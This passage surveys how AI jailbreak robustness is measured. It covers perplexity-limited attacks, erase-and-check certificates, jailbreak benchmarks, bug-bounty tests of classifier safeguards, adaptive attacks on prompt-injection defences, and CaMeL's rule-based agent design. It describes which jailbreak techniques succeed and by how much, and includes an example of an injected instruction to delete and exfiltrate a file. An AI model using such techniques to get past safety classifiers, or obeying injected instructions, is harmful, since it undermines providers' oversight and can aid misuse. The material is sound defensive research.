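For this reason, they also report how much computation each attack uses. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token in its input or output, so processing 1,000 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations. Against a Llama 2 model of that size, the strongest attack typically needed 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations without the perplexity limit and 5.2 × 10¹⁶ with it. The threat model doesn't cap this number, but reporting it lets readers compare attacks given the same amount of computation. However, an attacker who copies a finished jailbreak from the internet would need no computation to find it.

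### How the limit changed the rankings

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. They first applied the limit to the attacks as published, then redesigned each attack to search only among permitted prompts.

| Attack | What it does to the request | No limit | Published attack, with limit | Redesigned attack, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Puts it in a template and adds a suffix found by random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
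| GCG | Adds a suffix found with the model's gradients | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Puts text refined by a language model in front of it | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite it | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Adds a suffix sampled from a language model | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper gives GCG's average in the fourth column as 9%, but its figures for the ten models average about 1%.)

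With the published attacks, the limit moved PRS from first place to last and made fluent, model-written jailbreaks look like the main threat. Redesigning the attacks restored the original order, and PRS lost only seven percentage points. Evaluations of early image defences contained a similar mistake, since they used only attacks that hadn't been adapted to the defence. Here the mistake was easy to find because the written limit let an attacker check whether each candidate prompt was allowed.

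The limit also affected some models more than others. It reduced PRS's success rate from 82% to 63% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1.

Prompts that pass the perplexity limit can still be unnatural. One successful suffix included the words "people mention place daily life The to you". Its perplexity was 36,045, just under the limit, while the suffix that PRS had found without a limit had a perplexity of about 12 million. A stricter limit, which 95% of ordinary text satisfied, held PRS to a success rate of about 25% on Llama 2, but a provider that used it would reject many more innocent prompts.

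Even the looser threshold excludes a lot of ordinary language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests, the filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese. These requests were harmful, but the filter depends only on word pairs, so it would presumably reject harmless Finnish at a similar rate. The permitted set is therefore a poor approximation of natural text in some languages, much as a norm ball poorly approximates the set of changes that preserve meaning.

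### Certificates for added text

A limit on the amount of added text makes it possible to prove something about every permitted attack. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that a jailbreaker has no reason to hide the changes from people, so the added text can be obvious nonsense and even longer than the request. If the attacker may add at most d tokens at the end of a harmful request x, the perturbation set is

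U(x) = { x followed by a : a has at most d tokens }

Their defence, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Suppose the request has 12 tokens and the attacker adds five. The program runs the filter on all 17 tokens, then on the first 16, the first 15, and so on until it has erased d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. After five deletions, the filter sees the original request. If it flags that request, the attack fails whatever the five extra tokens were. Therefore

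share of attacked requests rejected ≥ share of original requests the filter flags

Researchers can calculate the right-hand side without running an attack. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests in its test. But its training examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so it might do worse on requests from other sources.

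A filter that flagged everything would get a perfect certificate, so performance on harmless prompts also matters. Erase-and-check correctly accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts with either filter when it deleted up to 30 tokens from the end. Kumar and colleagues don't certify "harmless" answers, because an attacker has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. The certificate protects only "harmful" answers, and only against additions, which helps explain how it can cover 30 tokens when edit-distance certificates for film reviews typically covered two words.

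The cost depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 30-token prompt and at most six added tokens, the number of versions to check is:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, checking for six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt, while checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds. More checks also give more chances for a false alarm. A faster version that tried a random 30% of the possible deletions from the end of the prompt caught over 90% of prompts attacked with GCG, but it has no certified guarantee.

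This protection depends on the filter recognising the original request and on the prompt containing that request intact. GCG's 20-token suffix leaves the request intact, but translation and PAIR's rewriting do not. PRS also leaves it intact but adds text on both sides. Kumar and colleagues can extend the certificate to several blocks of added text, but for two blocks the number of checks grows with the square of the prompt's length. They leave changes to the request itself for future work.

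### Benchmarks with one message or several

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to one text message and no access to the model's internals. The benchmark, from the AI-testing consortium MLCommons, excludes multi-turn conversations, images, tool-using agents, and any change to the model's training or weights.

Within those limits, Maple and colleagues apply 12 published techniques to 264 harmful requests, without searching for the best prompt. They keep their choice of techniques secret so that developers can't train models to resist those particular ones. Because nobody adapts the attacks to the system being tested, a system that scores well may still be vulnerable to a better single-message attack.

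One study tested eight open-weight models on each request with and without a jailbreak, and dropped one technique because the automated judge couldn't handle it. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference termed the resilience gap. This gap averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models. For three of the five larger ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attacks reduced unsafe responses. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have misread their replies.

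Under attack, unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while those involving sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Without the starting rates, the two subjects would seem about equally well protected. Role-play and template attacks succeeded most often, at 35.7%, while attacks that changed only the surface of the text, such as unusual encodings, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time.

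The judge is a serious weakness. On 859 human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those error rates applied to the whole benchmark, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses, even if all of them were safe. It flagged 18.65%, so the labelled sample can't be representative, and its error rates can't be used to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to one another.

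The survey *SoK* gives the attacker more freedom. The attacker may hold a conversation, see the model's internals and revise prompts after each response, but may not retrain the model, see its training data or write the start of its reply. The survey tests 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and early 2025. One attack, LLM-Adaptive, uses the model's output probabilities to search for effective text. It succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models, but no more than 5% on the other four, which included o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

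The survey classes only one of its 13 attacks, ActorBreaker, as multi-round. ActorBreaker succeeded on 53% of requests to o1-mini and 35.5% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and disguises it as another task, succeeded on 68.5% and 79.5%, respectively. ActorBreaker was the most successful attack on only one of the ten models, so excluding multi-round attacks would have left the highest success rate unchanged on the other nine. However, one attack is a small sample from which to judge multi-round attacks in general.

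A test limited to single messages in English could have made Hidden State Guard, a defence that blocks prompts according to the model's internal representations, look almost perfect. *SoK* tested it on two models, and it cut the success of 11 attacks by at least 96%. The two exceptions were ActorBreaker, which spreads an attack over several messages, and Multijail, which exploits weaknesses in how models handle different languages. The defence cut ActorBreaker's success by only 32% on one model and 46% on the other, and Multijail's by 20% and 49%.

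### The case for narrow problems

Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should accept such gaps in some of their work to measure progress reliably. They say a typical jailbreak study combines too many uncertain steps, from collecting requests to judging replies, so they suggest studying some steps separately.

One suggestion is to test for a single, easily recognised failure, such as whether a model uses slurs when told to. A program can detect slurs much more reliably than it can detect harm in general. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. An attack on this model has a clear goal, and researchers know that at least one successful prompt exists. If the attack fails, they know the search was inadequate, whereas a failed jailbreak on an ordinary model could also mean that no successful prompt exists.

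The proposal assumes that attacks are weak mainly because their search methods are poor, and that better methods developed on simple problems will also work on realistic ones. PRS provides some support for this, because it adapted to the perplexity limit with little loss. But Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that some important jailbreaks came from people, not automated searches. Putting a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely got past most leading models of the time. Such prompts are ordinary English, so they would probably satisfy the perplexity limit, but an attack that only searches for suffixes would never produce them.

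Schwinn and colleagues also concede that narrow tests can create false confidence. For example, image classifiers that were robust to changes within a norm ball failed on simple colour changes. Real products combine a model with filters and monitoring, and attackers can look for weaknesses in any of these. They therefore want narrow problems to complement realistic testing, and don't expect any single study to do both.

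### Limits that a provider can enforce

Real attackers don't have to write natural text or stop after one message, so a good score under these limits is not evidence that a model is safe to release. This is less of a problem when researchers compare two search methods, since both work under the same limits.

Whether attackers would choose to stay within a perplexity limit matters less when a provider can enforce it. The provider can calculate the perplexity of every prompt and reject those above the threshold, including nonsense strings. An image service can't enforce a norm ball this way because it never sees the original picture. The perplexity limit can therefore be part of the defence as well as an assumption about the attacker, although the Finnish results show that enforcing it might block harmless prompts in Finnish.

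The limit on added text is harder to enforce. Erase-and-check receives only the finished prompt, so it can't detect which tokens the attacker added or whether there were more than d. A provider could cap prompt length, but this would also stop people from submitting long documents, and a short prompt can still contain a reworded request.

Limiting users to one message would be easy in a translation tool but would defeat the purpose of a chatbot. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from splitting a harmful request across separate sessions.

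## Jailbreak threat models that limit the attacker's effort

Some developers let the attacker submit any prompt, with no limit on perplexity or added text, and instead specify the attacker's goal and how much time, skill and money the attacker has. A system is robust in this sense if breaking it takes more effort or money than the attacker is willing to spend.

Suppose an attacker would pay up to $5,000 for a working jailbreak. If finding one takes an expert 30 hours at $200 an hour, it costs $6,000 and the attacker gives up. The same defence fails if the attacker would pay $10,000, or if a program can find the jailbreak for $60. Robustness is then a matter of degree, and any claim that a model is robust applies only to attackers with particular goals and costs.

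### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop people without scientific training from using a language model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that such a person would need detailed help with many steps and couldn't check the answers. Their main concern is therefore a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. A jailbreak that works on only one question or produces only vague answers matters much less in this threat model.

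The researchers describe the forbidden set H in a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For instance, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations for both lists, and the researchers expand them with translations, rewordings and known jailbreak techniques. They then train two classifiers on the conversations. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. This method needs no limit on prompts, but it does need a description of H.

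To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to find a jailbreak that worked on ten questions, offering up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively participated. They could write any prompt, knew the system's architecture, and for most of the program could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

A language model graded the answers using a checklist of important details for each question. The researchers built the checklists from answers given by a version of the model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of those unguarded answers. For example, if the unguarded answers averaged 12 checklist items, an answer needed at least six to pass.

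The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and no tester passed on more than six across all their reports. Whether any of the nine reports contained a universal jailbreak depends on how much detail is required and how many questions count as a "vast majority".

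The grading probably overstated some successes. Many high-scoring answers were long and full of general information, or responded to questions that the tester had reworded until they seemed harmless. On the other hand, Sharma and colleagues excluded one apparent universal jailbreak because it relied on a software bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a harmful reply. The exclusion is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker could still use such a bug.

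The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. However, it covered only chemical weapons, and the bounty testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, never tested the later version.

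### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined human testing with low refusal rates. Further tests of the original design had shown that attackers could disguise harmful content from classifiers that read the prompt and reply separately, so the new classifier reads them together. This increased the computation needed by half. To reduce it, the researchers added a first check that uses little computation and sends only suspicious conversations to the more demanding classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

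Testers attacked each system with eight questions, for rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to at least six of the eight. The pass mark is again half the unguarded score.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost relative to the first system | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
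|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Joint, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | None reported | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None reported | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. If the final version were as vulnerable per query as the system in the third row, testers would still have a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it were as vulnerable as the first system, the chance would be 12%. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the reward rules before testing the last two systems.

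The results also depend on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a method that works on most of the questions. However, they report that nobody found one for the final version, because no attack worked on all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six, so it arguably meets their definition.

A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that could evade the original classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that other attacks may degrade the model less. Zhu and colleagues later found that the strongest known attack only slightly reduces the model's ability, which supports that warning.

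### Time to success in other evaluations

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a similar definition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. The institute looks for attacks that make a model give forbidden information nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. By the time of the report, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

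The time required varied greatly. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours to break the later one. Anthropic's figures look higher:

| System | What the attack had to work on | Time spent by successful attackers |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's earlier model | A high share of biological-misuse requests | 10 minutes |
| UK institute's later model | A high share of biological-misuse requests | Over 7 hours |
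| Anthropic's separate classifiers | All eight questions | 27 hours on average |
| Anthropic's joint classifier | All eight questions | 100 hours |
| Anthropic's final version | At least six of eight questions | 30 hours |

These times can't be ranked against each other, because the testers, questions and pass marks differed. Anthropic's figures are also self-reported and leave out everyone who failed. Testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. The 30-hour figure estimates how long a successful attacker needs. The total is closer to the hours someone would have to pay for if they hired a similar crowd without knowing who would succeed.

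A single figure for the effort needed to jailbreak a model can also be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could take much longer to break for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Models with downloadable weights were quick to break because users can remove their safeguards.

Developers' own documents often use other measures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a substantial improvement, but an attacker can concentrate on the prompts that work, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how long finding them takes. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

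In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* describes a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much capability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover and weaponize. That September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the top level. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak could work on many requests and still receive a lower grade.

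### Letting the attacker move second

Anthropic's testers attacked systems whose defences were already final. Many other researchers test language-model defences on a fixed collection of old attacks, or run a standard attack program without adapting it to the defence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much this matters by adapting attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks came from several kinds of search program and a competition with more than 500 people. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in material the model will read, such as an email or a file.

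The original papers for most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95% against two defences that use extra prompting to keep the model on the user's task, and from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist prompt injections. Circuit breakers failed on every request in the test. The most resistant of the four filters let through 71% of attacks.

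One defence, MELON, relies partly on a hidden prompt. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but most of the apparent security came from weak testing.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled an automated judge. They caution against comparing the 12 defences with each other, because they tested each one using its original evaluation. Constitutional Classifiers weren't among the 12, so the results don't measure their robustness.

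They also disagree with measuring robustness by effort. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They accept that cryptography's security also depends on how much computation an attack needs, but breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone has. They argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics chips can break in 24 hours shouldn't be considered secure in the same way.

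This is a strong objection to calling such a defence secure, but a delay can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute argues that good safeguards on the most capable models can give governments and others time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. A day of computing may also deter an amateur who doesn't know how to run the attack. Nasr and colleagues didn't try to measure how much the 12 defences added to attackers' effort, so their success rates can't settle that question.

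### Detecting a jailbreak and updating the defence

Developers can update their defenses after an attacker succeeds. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block similar ones, instead of trying to build a fixed system that withstands every attack.

In Peng and colleagues' best method, the developer observes one successful example of a jailbreak strategy. A language model then writes many imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and the developer retrains an input filter on these and on harmless prompts. The researchers tested this with six strategies and three guarded models. After the developer had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for modified versions. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was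 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy.

However, the researchers chose the modifications in advance, and no attacker studied the updated filter and tried again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the response method might design new strategies to evade it. The method also has no proven limit on how many attacks will succeed, unlike the online learners that Montasser and colleagues studied.

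Rapid response depends on noticing the first successful jailbreak. Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations to find jailbreaks, pays people to report them, and hires companies to monitor forums and black markets. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and avoids these classifiers could use it for much longer.

Rapid response also depends on the first successful jailbreaks doing little harm. If a developer takes three days to detect and block each jailbreak, an attacker who needs a month of help will be interrupted repeatedly, but one who needs a single answer will get it before the block. Peng and colleagues therefore say that rapid response alone may be inadequate where one harmful output could cause substantial damage.

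Sharma and colleagues' threat model is more favourable to the defender because it assumes that a weapons project takes many steps. They estimate its difficulty using their most successful tester, who got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, the chance of succeeding at ten steps in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this calculation treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. In the bounty program, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. An attacker could also keep the answers from one jailbreak and use another to get the rest.

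A 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows that governments may be less willing to tolerate an attacker's first success. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and that complying meant removing access for everyone. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made the model available again worldwide by early July. ThreatCluster describes a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to exploit the reported vulnerability. The classifier could be a successful rapid response to one jailbreak, but it doesn't settle whether a narrow jailbreak should have counted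 as a failure.

### What hours of testing can show

Testers spent 4,720 hours on Sharma and colleagues' prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour of testing has the same small chance of success, this implies, with 95% confidence, that similar testers would need at least about 1,600 hours on average to find one. Even under this favourable assumption, the result doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists.

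The testers' hours probably weren't interchangeable, though. The 183 active testers averaged about 26 hours each. If an attack takes one person 100 hours of trial and error, as the universal jailbreak of the joint classifier did, many people could each stop after 26 hours without finding it, however large their combined total.

Incentives also matter. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the prototype's bounty program, or about $20 for each estimated hour of testing, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people with stronger incentives might find more powerful attacks. But the test was easier than a real attack in one way, because testers learned which of their answers had passed, and a novice trying to build a weapon wouldn't get this feedback.

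But novices can use jailbreaks that other people have found. The UK institute's expert needed only 10 minutes to break the earlier model because a suitable vulnerability was already public. Until the developer blocks a published jailbreak, other attackers can use it without spending the hours it took to find.

Automation can reduce the attacker's effort even when nobody publishes anything. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty program, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks in the system whose first check uses little compute. The bounty testers had found none in 569,000 queries. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Human testing had seemed stricter in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 comparison on selected defences, where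 people collectively succeeded in every case and the search program succeeded in 69%.

An estimate based on human hours can therefore become outdated even if the defence doesn't change. Anthropic now runs its bounty continuously through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, where people can report universal jailbreaks in its released systems. The program also lets the company test whether its monitoring detects these jailbreaks.

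## Defining the forbidden outcome exactly and allowing any input

Unlike estimates of an attacker's effort, proofs stay valid when someone finds a better attack. But the certificates for images and text covered only inputs close to an original. Software engineers can sometimes prove that a program never fails in an exactly defined way, whatever input it receives. Doing the same for an AI system would mean replacing the limit on inputs with an exact definition of the forbidden outcome.

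### Memory safety on any input

A memory-safe program never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. Attackers often exploit programs that do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a software-verification company. In the project, Claude wrote proofs about existing programs, work that used to take experts years.

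The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to find crashes. The researchers restated each test's expected outcome as a mathematical property of the compiled program, and Claude tried to prove it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests of 123 open-source libraries. They guarantee that each test program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB.

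RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists bugs that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could try them all.

A proof can cover every input because it follows the program's instructions instead of running it on one file after another. Suppose a file starts with a number n, followed by n bytes of data, and the program copies the data into a block of memory with 100 places, numbered 0 to 99. If an attacker sets n to 5,000, the program overwrites whatever lies beyond the block. To prevent this, the programmer adds a check that stops the program if n is above 100. The copying loop uses a counter i, which starts at 0, rises by 1 after each byte and stops the loop when it reaches n. Whenever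 the program writes a byte,

0 ≤ i < n ≤ 100

so the byte goes into one of the 100 places. This argument uses nothing about the contents of the file, so it holds for every file.

Jia and colleagues used intervals in a similar way for word substitutions. Their intervals can widen at every layer of a network, whereas a programmer can add a check that keeps n at 100 or below.

The proof also requires a formula for the failure, which here is a byte written outside the block. Nobody can write a similar formula for "this picture doesn't show a cat" or "this reply would help a criminal". A proof about a classifier or chatbot therefore has to establish something else, such as that the answer stays the same throughout a norm ball.

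Claude's errors in writing a proof pose little risk. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof. The checker is a small, verified program, so it is much more reliable than a model that judges jailbreaks.

### What the proofs leave out

The guarantees apply to a mathematical model of a computer. EconoTimes reports that this model assumes a single-threaded program, a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. The libraries could still have other bugs.

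Software outside the proof can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified version of the compression program zlib. The test revealed a buffer overflow, the same kind of error as in the copying example, in the Lean runtime, which the verified program needs to run.

A correct proof may also leave out a property that matters. A memory-safe program can still delete all of a user's files. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how the software should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong.

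Logic bugs are a good example. These are errors that break a program's own rules, often without crashing it. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), the rules are implicit, which makes the bugs harder to find. The company's researchers tested how much it helps to write a rule down. They asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 logic bugs that people had already reported. In some trials it received only the source code, and in others the researchers also stated the rule that the code broke. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results, which include these:

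| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule as well |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a specification, because the researchers supplied the exact rule each program violated. An engineer writing a specification doesn't know in advance which rule will matter.

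The results from code alone are some evidence against the method reading, since the model had to work out for itself what counted as a failure. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the 21 bugs this way. It may have remembered some of them, because Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall most of the bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing any code. But it also found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled, so a model can sometimes reconstruct a missing definition of failure. The researchers still needed a definition to score the test, so they counted a bug as found only if the model's input produced different results before and after the official repair.

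### Rules for an agent's actions

Prompt injections are instructions that attackers hide in documents. They can do real damage when a language-model agent follows them, because agents can send email, edit files and spend money. Nasr and colleagues defeated defences that use extra prompting or training to make the model ignore these instructions.

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025 with CaMeL, a system that limits what an agent can do even if a document fools the model that reads it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts. A privileged language model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing any untrusted data. A quarantined language model reads the untrusted data but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan and checks each action against a set of rules.

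For example, suppose a user asks an agent to email the draft budget to the address in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this plan:

1. Open the meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the address.
3. Open the draft budget.
4. Email the budget to that address.

An attacker has added a line to the notes that tells the agent to delete the budget and send a copy to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow this instruction, but it cannot delete or send anything, and the plan contains no deletion step. The attacker can only change the result of step 2, by getting the quarantined model to return the outside address.

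CaMeL deals with this by keeping a record for every piece of data, listing where the data came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each action, a rule written in ordinary code uses these records to allow or deny it. Suppose only the five members of the finance team may read the budget, and the email rule requires every recipient to have permission to read the attachment. The interpreter then blocks sending the budget to the outside address, however the attacker worded the line in the notes.

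This rule defines a forbidden outcome exactly and needs no limit on the text the attacker writes, but it does need limits on the attacker's access. The user's request has to be trustworthy, and the attacker must not be able to change the rules, the interpreter or the list of permitted readers.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while reading data that contains hidden instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the performance loss as fairly modest and reports much better security than three simpler defences: restricting the agent to tools that seem relevant, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. CaMeL's design is a stronger reason for confidence than any benchmark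 score, because the interpreter's decision doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

The rules can't prevent every harm, though. If the attacker substitutes the address of another member of the finance team, the rule still allows the budget to be sent, and it goes to the wrong person. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, the attacker can make the summary false. CaMeL can record that the summary came from an untrusted document, but it has no rule for checking whether it is true. CaMeL also doesn't stop users from making harmful requests, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

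A rule that allows or denies single actions can't guarantee that a required action happens, such as sending the budget before a deadline. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, partly to cover such requirements, but someone still has to write them down. Rules can also be too strict. If the company hires an outside auditor and nobody updates the list of permitted readers, the interpreter will block a legitimate email to the auditor.

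### Strong Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go has an exact definition of failure because its rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. An attacker may make any legal move, and the best programs play far better than people. If an exact definition of failure were enough, Go programs should be among the easiest AI systems to make robust.

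In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary could win even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned to play the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

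*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, well above the 64 that make it superhuman. Yet the adversary generally plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. The defense against the ring attack is also easy to explain to a novice.

Tseng and colleagues had to define a robust Go program before they could test any defences. A program may lose simply because its opponent is better, so a loss isn't always a sign of weakness. In theory, they could compare the program's result against its worst possible opponent with the result of perfect play. But finding that opponent is too hard, and any adversary they train can show only a minimum level of vulnerability. They therefore used three more practical standards. A robust program shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a human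 would avoid, an adversary should need a lot of computation to learn to beat it, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching for longer.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was already in place, because KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to find out whether KataGo's architecture had caused the problem.

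Training on known attacks worked well against those attacks. With enough search, the program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. New adversaries did much better:

| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
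| Hand-made examples, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. People barely notice the differences between them, but the defended programs didn't generalise from the rings in their training to the new ones.

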